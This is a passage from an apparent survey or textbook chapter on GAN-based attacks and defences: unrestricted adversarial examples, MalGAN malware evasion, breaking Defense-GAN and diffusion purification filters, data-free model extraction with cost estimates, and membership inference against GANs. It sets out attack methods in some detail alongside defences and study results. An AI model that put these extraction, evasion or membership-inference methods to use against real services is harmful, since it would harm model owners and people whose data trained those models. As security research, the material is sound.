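AdvGAN still starts from an existing picture. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed that requirement. They trained a conditional GAN, whose generator g takes a label as well as a latent vector z, so that it can produce a 3 or a 7 on request. They then searched for a latent vector whose picture looks like one digit to people and another to the target model. The search minimises

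−log f(wrong label | g(z, true label)) + λ₁ × (distance of z from its starting point) − λ₂ log c(true label | g(z, true label))

Here f( · | · ) is the target's confidence in a label, and c is a second classifier, trained along with the GAN, that keeps the picture recognisable. The distance term, which ignores small movements, keeps the search near a random starting point. Without it, the search might return the same picture every time. Each picture needs its own search, so this attack is slower than AdvGAN but has more freedom.

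The search works because small changes to many latent numbers add up. Suppose the target's score changes by 0.5 for each unit change in any one of 100 latent numbers. Changing all of them by 0.1 in the most harmful direction changes the score by 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which may be enough to change the label.

Two of the targets had certified defences. For a given digit, a certificate is a mathematical proof that no picture within a certain distance will receive a different label. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the certificates limited the success of any attack to 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues reported success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%.

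The proofs are still correct, but they apply only when Φ(x), the set of permitted inputs, is limited to pictures within 0.1 of an existing digit x. For Song and colleagues' attacker, the set contains every picture that people would read as the right digit. A newly generated 7 can be far from every 7 in the collection, in which case no certificate covers it. Song and colleagues say they have not broken the original defence, because they consider a different threat model. A company that relied on such a certificate would need to check whether its attackers are confined to small changes, since someone who uploads a photograph to an identity service, for example, is not.

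Each success rate is the share of pictures that most of five crowd workers read as the intended digit. It counts only pictures that had already fooled the classifier, so it does not measure how often a search succeeds. Generated 1s were the least convincing, and crowd workers read only 48.3% and 57.3% of them as 1s.

Adversarial training fared no better than the certificates. In these tests, the attacker wanted one particular wrong label:

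| Dataset | Task | Success of small changes | Success of new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | Photographed digits | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | Gender from a face | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because in the small-change attacks any wrong label counted as a success and the changes had to stay within a size limit. Still, the difference is large enough to show that a model trained to resist small changes can remain easy to fool in other ways.

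Crowd workers shown a generated digit beside a real one identified the fake 76.8% of the time when the digits targeted one certified defence and 78.2% when they targeted the other. For small-change attacks, the limit on the change was raised until they succeeded about as often as the generated digits. The resulting images were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%. Generated images of this quality might pass where nobody checks them, but a careful human reviewer would often notice them.

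The pictures also transferred only moderately to other classifiers. The most vulnerable of these misclassified 22.9% of the pictures made to fool one MNIST classifier, or 37.0% if the attacker also added a little noise. The GAN had been trained on every available picture in each dataset, including the test pictures, so an attacker with less suitable auxiliary data would probably do worse.

Later work has applied the definition to other tasks. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) applies it to object detection, for images in which a detector finds an object that is not there.

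### Malware and the problem of working programs

A generated image can be used as is, but generated malware also has to run. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) proposes MalGAN, an attack that works on feature vectors, which are lists of measurements of a program, such as which system functions it uses.

In MalGAN, the attacker trains a substitute detector to reproduce the target's classifications, and a generator to change malware feature vectors so that the substitute classifies them as harmless. The substitute replaces the discriminator, so no separate network checks that the result is realistic. Hu and Tan report that MalGAN reduced the detection rate to nearly zero.

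They call this a black-box attack because malware authors usually cannot see a detector's design or parameters. But an attacker who changes feature vectors has to know what the entries mean, and a security company may keep its list of features secret. Biggio and Roli raise this objection to the idea of "zero knowledge". According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), a later version of MalGAN used different data to build the detector's and the attacker's feature lists. This is a fairer test of what an outsider could do, although the attacker still has to guess what kind of feature the detector uses.

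Where the detector runs also affects how freely an attacker can collect verdicts. If it runs on the attacker's own computer, they may be able to collect as many as they like without the defender noticing. If it runs on the defender's servers, each query may also give the defender a sample of the malware.

The dispute is not only about access but also about whether the generated vectors correspond to working programs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the programs. Software can easily calculate a vector from a program, but there is no general way to turn a vector back into a program, and some vectors do not match any working program. Suppose a detector records whether a program connects to the internet. A generator might change that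 entry to "no" for malware meant to send stolen files to its author. The vector would look harmless, but a program that matched it could not send the files.

Adding features is safer than removing them, but it can also go wrong. New code makes a program larger and may add other measurable traits, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The finished program then has a different vector from the one the generator chose, and the detector may still recognise it. Pierazzi and colleagues also prove necessary and sufficient conditions for an attack on real objects to exist, and rank the existing strategies for malware among the weakest in robustness.

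A near-zero detection rate on feature vectors is therefore evidence of a weakness in the classifier, but much weaker evidence that a security product is at risk. To show that, researchers would have to build the changed programs, confirm that they still behave as before, and test the product on them. The malware survey lists later GAN attacks that work on a program's bytes, which are closer to real files.

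Hu and Tan also claim that MalGAN makes it hard to defend a detector by retraining it. Gilmer and colleagues' argument about who moves first implies that this holds only if the attacker can retrain the generator after each detector update, which requires new verdicts from the updated detector each time.

### A GAN as a filter

Defenders can use a generator to clean inputs before the model sees them. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa train a GAN on unaltered pictures and replace each incoming picture x with the closest one that the generator can produce:

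1. Draw several random latent vectors as starting points.
2. From each one, take a fixed number of gradient steps that reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated picture and x.
3. Give the classifier the closest picture found.

Because the generator was trained only on unaltered pictures, it should reproduce the digit or face but not the attacker's changes. The defence does not require knowing the attack and works with any classifier.

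On MNIST, a strong white-box attack reduced the accuracy of four undefended classifiers to between 3 and 14%. With the filter, their accuracy stayed between 92 and 99%. On a gender classification task with small photographs of faces, accuracy under the same attack was 75 to 82%.

The number of steps is hard to choose. In one test on MNIST, accuracy on ordinary digits rose from 92.7% with 25 steps to 99.6% with 1,600. Accuracy under attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and then fell to 90.8%, because a long search starts to reproduce the attacker's noise. The researchers concede that a defender may struggle to find good settings without knowing the attack, and that a poorly trained GAN would reduce accuracy on all inputs.

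It is also slow. With 200 steps and ten starting points, cleaning one small greyscale image took about 0.68 seconds on a graphics card of the time. The face recognition company in the worked example can allow only 0.05 seconds per query.

### How the filter failed

An attacker who uses gradients against the filter has to calculate backwards through every step of its search. Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as a strength, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, saw it as a warning sign. The white-box attack in the original tests could change inputs by any amount, so it should have succeeded every time, but its success rate was at most about 30%. They concluded that the attack had probably failed because its gradients were useless, and that deceptive inputs might still exist.

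They first looked among the generator's own outputs for digits that fool the classifier. A perfect filter would leave such a digit unchanged, because the closest generated picture is the digit itself. They found one every time, with changes about 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. But the attack failed against the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moves even a generated digit to a slightly different one. Bauer and Bindschaedler suggest that inputs made by generative models may defeat this kind of filter because they contain no separate perturbation to remove. That is right for a perfect filter, but it did not hold for the real Defense-GAN in this attack.

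Their second attack ran the real filter to see what the classifier would receive, but calculated the gradients as if the filter left the picture unchanged. Gradients from this method, called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), are inexact but often point in a useful direction. The attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%. Athalye and colleagues give its success rate as 45% in one place and 50% in another, and present the attack as only a partial success. Of the seven defences they defeated at least in part, Defense-GAN held up best. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar filter with a different kind of generative model, fell from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

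Defense-GAN did worse against a later attack, described in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). This attack also searches the generator's outputs, but it averages over random noise so that the picture still fools the classifier after the filter has changed it. Defense-GAN withstood only 3% of these attacks in one test and kept 5% accuracy in another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the defence broken, which seems fair on this evidence, though most of it comes from handwritten digits.

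Few later GAN defences have been tested in ways that would reveal such a failure. In the review by Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues, which covers studies up to June 2026, only 6.9% of 231 experimental studies repeated their runs, and 13.4% removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. None of the 150 possible comparisons between studies had equivalent data splits and preprocessing.

### Filters based on diffusion models

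Diffusion models produce better pictures than most GANs, so researchers tried them as filters. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to the incoming picture to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much destroys what the picture shows. In face recognition, too much noise could make the filter return a convincing picture of somebody else.

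The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but also said that the method was too slow for real-time use and could not handle changes to colours. Later tests suggest that this accuracy was too high. Calculating the exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the original test used a method that needed less, which *NADD* (2026) warns can overstate robustness. A stricter test in *ADBM* (2024) calculated the full gradient and averaged it over many random draws. In that test, DiffPure's accuracy was 45.83% under attack and 90.49% on ordinary pictures.

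BPDA, the approximation used against Defense-GAN, is unreliable against diffusion filters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that it suits blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean picture almost unchanged. Diffusion filters alter even clean pictures considerably, so the approximate gradients are misleading. A diffusion filter that withstands BPDA may therefore still be vulnerable to a different attack.

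Randomness may explain much of the remaining protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers that the filter would use, and concluded that these filters mostly misdirect the attacker and cannot remove the harmful changes. If so, the defender depends on keeping each random draw secret, and an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly gets a new draw each time.

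Strong tests require a lot of computation, which limits what researchers can learn from them. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that reduced a diffusion filter's accuracy to an average of 28.1% on 64 pictures that the model had originally classified correctly. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors, or about 1.5 processor-hours per picture. An earlier attempt, using a stand-in for the filter that needed less computation, had left accuracy at 69%. *NADD* tests on 512 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points at 50% accuracy, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better.

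Some attackers ignore the usual size limit. DiffBreak makes smooth, gradual changes across a picture and measures them by how similar the result looks to the original. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion filters had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. As with Song and colleagues' new digits, changing what the attacker was allowed to do made the attack far more successful. *TARO* also reports that its own filter holds up substantially better, but independent researchers still need to test that claim.

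Simple filters depend even more on the attacker not knowing about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters for AI agents that look at pictures of web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy on 60 web-shop pages was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the filter and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

### Both sides of GAN-based evasion

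| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make a model give any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer (an integrity violation). |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model's parameters while preparing the attack, or a substitute model. For malware, also the features that the detector measures. To beat a filter, how the filter works. |
| Attacker's access | Often none after training, except to submit the finished input. Training a substitute requires queries, and AdvGAN's developers do not say how many. |
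| Attacker's resources | Auxiliary data close to the model's normal inputs, and enough computing to train a GAN. Diffusion filters can add more than a processor-hour per picture. |
| Attacker's constraints | AdvGAN must keep its changes small. Song and colleagues' pictures only have to look right to people. Malware must still work. |
| Defender's goal | Keep accuracy high on deceptive inputs without losing much on ordinary ones. |
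| Defender's control | Adversarial training before release, and a filter in front of a hosted model. Users can remove the filter from a published model. |
| Defender's observation | The submitted input, and any queries used to train a substitute. Nothing of an attack prepared on a stolen or published model. |
| Defender's knowledge | Usually not which changes the attacker will allow themselves, although certificates and adversarial training both assume a limit. |
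| Defender's costs | Accuracy and training time for adversarial training; delay on every query for a filter. |
| Defender's timing | A hosted model can be replaced, but the attacker can then retrain the generator if they still have access. |

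## GANs used to copy a model through its answers

The rival firm in the worked example can query the service with its 20,000 auxiliary photographs, but an attacker copying a model that analyzes medical scans may have no suitable images. In data-free model extraction, the attacker instead trains a generator to produce the queries.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured how much suitable pictures help an attacker copy a model. Their target classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.5% accuracy, and they queried it with at most 50,000 different pictures. Pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave 66.6%, handwritten digits 37.2%, and random noise 10%, the same as guessing. A model that reads house numbers with 96.2% accuracy was much easier to copy, since noise alone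 gave a copy with 84.1% accuracy.

### A generator that looks for disagreement

The attacker trains a generator G and a copy S against each other:

min over S, max over G of E[ L(V(G(z)), S(G(z))) ]

V is the target model, z is a latent vector, and L measures how far apart the two models' answers are. A picture on which they already agree teaches the copy little, so the generator looks for pictures on which they differ. Each round has three steps:

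1. Generate pictures and adjust the generator so that the target and the copy disagree more.
2. Generate new pictures, send them to the target, and adjust the copy to match its answers.
3. Start again, unless the query budget has run out.

The copy takes the discriminator's place, and no network checks whether the pictures look real, so these methods are GAN-like but not GANs in the strict sense. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between the pictures their generator produced late in training and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Such a lack of resemblance to real photographs would be a serious handicap against the face recognition service, which returns a result only when it detects a face.

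Step 1 is difficult because the attacker has to know how a change to the generator's parameters θ would alter the disagreement. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

where x is the generated picture. The attacker owns the generator and can calculate ∂x/∂θ by backpropagation. But ∂L/∂x depends on the target's parameters, which the attacker cannot see, so the attacker estimates it by moving the picture a tiny distance ε in a random direction u:

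estimate = d × (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε × u

Here d is the number of values in the picture, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If ε is 0.001 and the disagreement rises from 0.5000 to 0.5002, the slope along u is 0.2, so the generator should move its pictures along u. Each estimate takes one query for the original picture and one for each direction tried.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, average over ten directions. Each round processes 128 pictures at a time, with one update to the generator and five to the copy, so it uses

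128 × (1 × (10 + 1) + 5) = 2,048 queries

When each gradient is estimated from ten directions, 11 of every 16 queries go towards training the generator. Truong and colleagues tried using only one direction, which reduced the generator's share to two in seven. On CIFAR-10, their copy reached 85% accuracy after 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. The gradient estimates can be very crude as long as they point roughly the right way. When the researchers reversed the direction at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never exceeded 20%.

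The copy's accuracy also depends on how the attack measures disagreement between the two models. Kariyappa and colleagues use KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, but its gradient shrinks as the copy improves. Truong and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the models' raw scores, which raised their copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%. They recover the raw scores by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average logarithm. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become scores of about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. This requires the probability of every class, but the face recognition service returns only one name and its score.

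### Published results and attempts to repeat them

| Target's task | Method | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | MAZE | 30 million | 91.0% | 82.9% | 0.91 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | MAZE | 30 million | 97.4% | 88.3% | 0.91 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | MAZE | 30 million | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.99 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Truong and colleagues | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 0.99 |
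| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | MAZE | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% | 0.97 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 |

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. Truong and colleagues rebuilt MAZE from its description, because its developers declined to share their code, and reached only 45.6% on CIFAR-10. They had reported 89.9% for their own method with 30 million queries, but Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, got 59.09% for it. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the range of pixel values the target expects, which may explain part of the gap.

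Truong and colleagues also concede that their query counts leave out the trials needed to find good settings, and that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. A first-time attacker would probably need more queries than the table shows.

The rival succeeds if its copy agrees with the service 90% of the time, and the ratio doesn't measure that either. If a target is right 95.5% of the time and its copy 88.1%, they could agree on between 83.6% and 92.6% of pictures, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

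### What the queries would cost

Suppose a query costs $0.01, as in the worked example, and the company limits each account to 2,000 queries a day, about what a large office's camera needs. Both numbers are invented.

| Attack | Queries | Cost | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 pictures against a CIFAR-10 model | 50,000 | $500 | 25 days | 1 |
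| MAZE with 100 training pictures, traffic signs | 1.25 million | $12,500 | 1.7 years | 11 |
| Truong and colleagues, house numbers | 2 million | $20,000 | 2.7 years | 17 |
| MAZE with 100 training pictures, CIFAR-10 | 10 million | $100,000 | 14 years | 84 |
| Truong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | $200,000 | 27 years | 167 |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | 30 million | $300,000 | 41 years | 250 |

The rival's $500 would pay for 24 of the roughly 14,600 rounds in the published MAZE attack. It would also pay for the entire attack in the top row, which produced a more accurate copy than the data-free attacks did.

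That comparison makes auxiliary data look somewhat better than it should, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of images. Kariyappa and colleagues also got a lower ratio with the same pairing, 0.89 compared with the 0.98 that Truong and colleagues found. Even so, auxiliary data reduces the number of queries by a factor of 400, so an attacker could use much worse data and still need fewer queries.

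In two variants of MAZE, Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 random pictures from the target's own training set and added a network that compares generated pictures with them, which makes the method a proper GAN. To reach a ratio of 0.90, the attacker then needed 1.25 million queries for traffic signs and 10 million for CIFAR-10, down from 30 million for each. An outsider would rarely have such pictures, though an insider might.

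The threat from data-free extraction depends on the price of queries. At $0.0001 per query, 20 million queries cost $2,000, which may be less than the cost of collecting specialised pictures. If the model runs on a phone the attacker owns, queries may cost nothing. Data-free extraction therefore seems most dangerous when suitable pictures are scarce and queries are cheap. In the face recognition company's case, pictures are plentiful and queries are expensive.

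### When the service returns only a label

Changing a picture by 0.001 almost never changes its label, so if the service returns only labels, the attacker's estimate contains no information about the target's slope. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest hiding the probabilities as a defence, although they expect this to make the attack harder, not necessarily impossible.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) avoids the problem by calculating gradients through the copy. The copy is a poor stand-in for the target at first but improves as it learns. The generator is trained to fool a discriminator, which is trained on unrelated pictures, and to produce equal numbers of pictures in each class, as classified by the copy. The unrelated pictures can even be drawings of overlapping shapes. Since training the generator no longer requires the target's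 answers, every query is used to train the copy. The attack uses about 8.1 million queries on CIFAR-10, compared with about 4 billion for an earlier labels-only method.

Nguyen and colleagues train two copies, and train the generator to produce pictures on which the copies disagree. If the copies give different labels, at least one of them must differ from the target, so querying the target on that picture exposes an error. With 10 million labels, this method produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 85.24% accuracy, compared with 95.55% for the target. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the copy reached only 56.42%, compared with 77.28% for the target.

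At $0.01 per query, 10 million labels would cost $100,000. Truong and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 would cost $200,000 and gave a slightly better copy. Hiding the probabilities defeats the older methods but does not make copying more expensive for an attacker who uses a newer one.

An attacker without real pictures also has trouble knowing when to stop. In one run of an earlier two-copy attack, accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. The attacker could not have measured this difference without real test pictures. Nguyen and colleagues reduce these swings by limiting how much the generator's pictures change between rounds. Auxiliary data, such as a small set of labelled photographs, would also help the attacker choose the best copy.

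### Attempts to need fewer queries

Some methods save queries by reusing old ones. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a labels-only attack that generates pictures near the boundaries between classes and trains on them repeatedly.

Other attacks replace the untrained generator, whose first pictures are noise, with a diffusion model that is already trained. *DiMEx*, by Thesia and Suthar (2026), searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, for pictures on which the target's predictions are uncertain. They report that after 2,000 queries, agreement on house numbers was 52.1% for *DiMEx* and 35.6% for a GAN-based attack. After 100,000 queries, it was 92.4% for *DiMEx* and 94.1% for the GAN-based attack.

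These figures need independent confirmation. The 52.1% is for a target that returns only labels, but the search as described maximises the uncertainty in the target's probabilities, which labels do not reveal. The GAN-based attack is supposed to be the one by Truong and colleagues, who needed 10 million queries, with full probabilities, to reach 85% accuracy. Here it reaches 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 labels.

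The attack is also not strictly data-free, since Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous number of real pictures. A public image generator gives every attacker some natural-looking pictures to use as auxiliary data. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) likewise uses diffusion-generated pictures, with a budget of 5,000 labels for CIFAR-10, which would cost $50 at the assumed price. If such attacks can produce accurate copies, query prices will offer little protection even to specialised models.

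### What the defender can do

According to theoretical work cited by Sanyal and colleagues, extraction is inevitable for any reasonably accurate model, even if its answers are partly random. The defender's realistic aim is then to make copying take more resources than the copy is worth.

A defender can perturb the probabilities that a model returns. This makes the gradients that older attacks estimate less accurate, but it also makes the scores less useful to customers and does not stop an attacker who uses only the top label. An attacker may also be able to remove the perturbation. According to Thesia and Suthar, *BESA* (2025) does this with a generative model when copying encoders, which return lists of features instead of labels.

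Some defences give misleading answers only to unnatural pictures. MisGUIDE, by Nguyen and colleagues, detects the noisy pictures typical of data-free attacks and returns predictions designed to ruin the copy. Customers who send unusual but legitimate pictures would also get these predictions, and an attacker could respond by switching to a diffusion model.

Thesia and Suthar propose a detector for that case. It checks whether several small models agree with the main one about a picture, and whether successive queries drift steadily in one direction, as they do in a search. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6%, compared with 61.2% for PRADA. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and added about 2 milliseconds per query. However, they tested it only against their own attack, in which they did not try to hide the drift. An attacker could mix several searches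 together to hide it. Like PRADA, the detector might also raise false alarms on successive frames from an office camera.

Query limits look strong in the cost table only if the attacker has one account. Kariyappa and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both expect attackers to spread their queries over many accounts, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) is a defence aimed at this kind of copying. Limits also do little against an attacker who needs only 50,000 queries.

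Watermarking is meant to prove that a model was copied, not to prevent the copying. The owner trains the model to behave in a distinctive way that a copy will inherit. *DeepTracer* (2025) ties this behaviour closely to the model's main task, presumably because, as Thesia and Suthar say, copying often removes fragile marks. Nguyen and colleagues object that the owner needs access to the copy's internals to check for the mark, and that a watermark does not stop an attacker from using the copy to prepare evasion attacks.

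### When the stolen model is a GAN

A generator's answers are samples, so an attacker can collect them and train another GAN on them. In *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), Hu and Pang distinguish accuracy extraction, which aims to reproduce what the target generates, from fidelity extraction, which aims to reproduce the distribution of the target's training data. Suppose mode collapse has left a hospital's GAN unable to generate scans of older patients. An accurate copy will have the same gap, while an attacker who wants fidelity will try to fill it.

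For classifiers, by contrast, accuracy usually means how often the copy's predictions are correct, and fidelity means how often they match the target's, including when the target is wrong.

Hu and Pang recommend query limits against accuracy extraction. Against fidelity extraction, they propose restricting the latent vectors to blends of others, or altering the generated pictures with noise, filters or compression. In their experiments, these measures made copies less faithful for the same number of queries. Honest customers also receive the altered pictures, so the defender has to decide how much quality to sacrifice.

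### Both sides of GAN-based extraction

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Train a copy that is as accurate as the target or agrees with it (a privacy violation). |
| Attacker's knowledge | The task and the form of the inputs, but not the parameters or the training data. |
| Attacker's access | Queries. MAZE and Truong and colleagues' method need the probability of every class; newer methods need only the label. |
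| Attacker's resources | About 2 to 30 million queries without data in the main published attacks, or perhaps 50,000 with similar pictures. Enough computing to train a generator and at least one copy. |
| Attacker's constraints | The service must accept the generated pictures. Without real pictures, the attacker cannot measure the copy's accuracy. |
| Defender's goal | Make a useful copy cost more than it is worth, without driving away honest customers. |
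| Defender's control | Prices, limits, account checks and the content of answers for a hosted model; a watermark added in training. |
| Defender's observation | Every query to a hosted model, though possibly spread over many accounts. Usually nothing of the finished copy. |
| Defender's knowledge | Usually not whether the attacker has similar pictures or a diffusion model, which largely determines how many queries the attack needs. |
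| Defender's costs | Less informative answers, delay, false alarms, and obstacles for new and heavy users. |
| Defender's timing | Limits and altered answers work only during the attack. The company cannot recall answers it has given, and a watermark helps only afterwards. |

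## GANs and whether a record was in the training data

A hospital that releases a GAN trained on its patients' scans may reveal who those patients are, even if nobody copies the model or reconstructs a scan. If the hospital treats only one disease, anyone who learns that a person's scan was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis.

An attacker targeting a classifier usually looks for high confidence scores, which are more common for records the model was trained on. A generator returns no such score, so the attacker needs other evidence. This can come from the discriminator or from the distance between the person's scan and the most similar scan the generator can produce.

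### Membership from a discriminator's scores

The earliest attacks of this kind on generative models come from Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*. A discriminator learns to give its training pictures high scores. If training goes on long enough, it overfits, which means that it picks up details of those particular pictures and gives new pictures of the same kind lower scores. An attacker who has the discriminator can use this as follows:

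1. Gather candidate records that include the n records in the training set.
2. Run each candidate through the discriminator.
3. Sort the candidates by score and name the top n as members.

An attacker who can only collect the generator's samples doesn't have the target's discriminator, so they train their own GAN, using the collected samples as the real data. If the target has overfitted, its samples resemble its training records more than they resemble other records of the same kind. The attacker's discriminator should then also score the training records higher, so the attacker can use it in step 2 in place of the target's.

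The table gives the share of the n guesses that were correct, for the best attack in each setting.

| What the attacker has | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Samples, plus 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Samples only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The training set for faces contained 1,323 of the 13,233 pictures. An attacker who had only samples therefore correctly identified about 529 members, compared with 132 for random guessing, but also mistook 794 other pictures for members.

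The result for retina scans is harder to interpret. The GAN was trained on scans that showed at least moderate disease, and the non-members seem to have been the remaining scans, from eyes with mild disease or none. A discriminator could separate the two groups partly by detecting the disease, which doesn't require memorising any individual scan.

The attack that used only samples worked best after about 1.6 million samples and 42 minutes of training on one graphics card. Hayes and colleagues put the cost at $2,352, based on what Google then charged for queries to image classifiers. At the worked example's price of $0.01 per query, it would cost $16,000.

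Longer training made the leak worse. For a GAN trained on the ten people with the most photographs, the discriminator attack's accuracy rose from 80% after 100 passes through the data to 98% after 400. BEGAN, a different design, leaked much less on CIFAR-10, where the attack's accuracy was 19%. A hospital can run the same attack on its own GAN and stop training once the pictures are good but the attack's accuracy is still low.

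### A ladder of access

The most successful attack in *LOGAN* requires the discriminator, which few outsiders will have because developers usually discard it. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes four levels of access and measures an attack at each.

Their own attacks assume that the more likely the generator is to produce a record, the more likely that record was in the training data. An attacker can't calculate the first probability exactly for a GAN, but can estimate it by averaging e^(−L) over many generated samples, where L is the distance from the record to a sample. Nearby samples dominate this average because e^(−L) falls from 0.37 at distance 1 to 0.007 at distance 5, so the attacks use only the nearest sample. For images, L combines the difference in pixel values with a measure of how different the two images look to people.

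- **Generated samples only.** The attacker collects 20,000 samples and finds the one nearest to the record.
- **Control of the latent vector.** The attacker chooses a latent vector, looks at the sample, and adjusts the vector by trial and error to bring the sample closer to the record.
- **The generator's parameters.** The attacker runs the same search with gradients, which makes it faster and more accurate.
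- **The discriminator.** The attacker reads off the discriminator's score, as in *LOGAN*.

Chen and colleagues measure success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The GANs in the next table learned from 20,000 celebrity photographs. PGGAN produced the most realistic pictures, and VAEGAN is a hybrid that also learns to reconstruct its training pictures.

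| Access | PGGAN | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated samples only | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Control of the latent vector | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The generator's parameters | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| The discriminator | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

For PGGAN, each extra kind of access helps the attacker. VAEGAN is an exception at the highest level of access, probably because it is trained to reconstruct pictures, which makes the search for a close match unusually informative. The search works less well against DCGAN, perhaps because its pictures are poor. If poor picture quality or mode collapse prevents a generator from producing anything like a certain training photograph, the distance to the closest match is large even though the photograph is a member.

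These figures are for the easier of two tests, in which the training set contained every photograph of each chosen person. In the harder test, photographs were chosen at random, so one person could have some in the training set and some outside it. This lowered the AUC for PGGAN with known parameters from 0.59 to 0.54. Both values leave out a correction that the table includes.

The comparison also suggests that an attacker with only samples may not need a GAN. *LOGAN*'s method scored 0.56 against PGGAN, barely more than the 0.54 from looking up the nearest sample. Against a GAN trained on the medical records of 64 patients, the nearest-sample method scored 0.91 and *LOGAN*'s scored 0.45.

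### Calibration and the size of the training set

Some pictures are easy for any generator to approximate. A face against a plain background will be close to some generated picture whether or not it was in the training set, while a face with an elaborate hat will be far from all of them. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a reference GAN on similar data that does not include the record, and subtracting its distance:

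calibrated distance = L(record, closest match from the target) − L(record, closest match from the reference)

Suppose the plain face is at distance 0.10 from the target's closest match and 0.09 from the reference's, and the face with the hat is at 0.30 from the target's and 0.45 from the reference's. The uncalibrated attack would pick the plain face as the more likely member. The calibrated distances are 0.01 for the plain face and −0.15 for the face with the hat, so the calibrated attack would pick the face with the hat, because the target reproduces it much better than a GAN that was not trained on it.

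When the attacker knew the generator's parameters, calibration raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68 for PGGAN and from 0.63 to 0.76 for VAEGAN. For the GAN trained on 64 patients, it lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.96, although the paper claims a consistent gain.

The size of the training set mattered more than calibration. The next table shows uncalibrated results for PGGAN.

| Photographs in the training set | Generated samples only | The generator's parameters |
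|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

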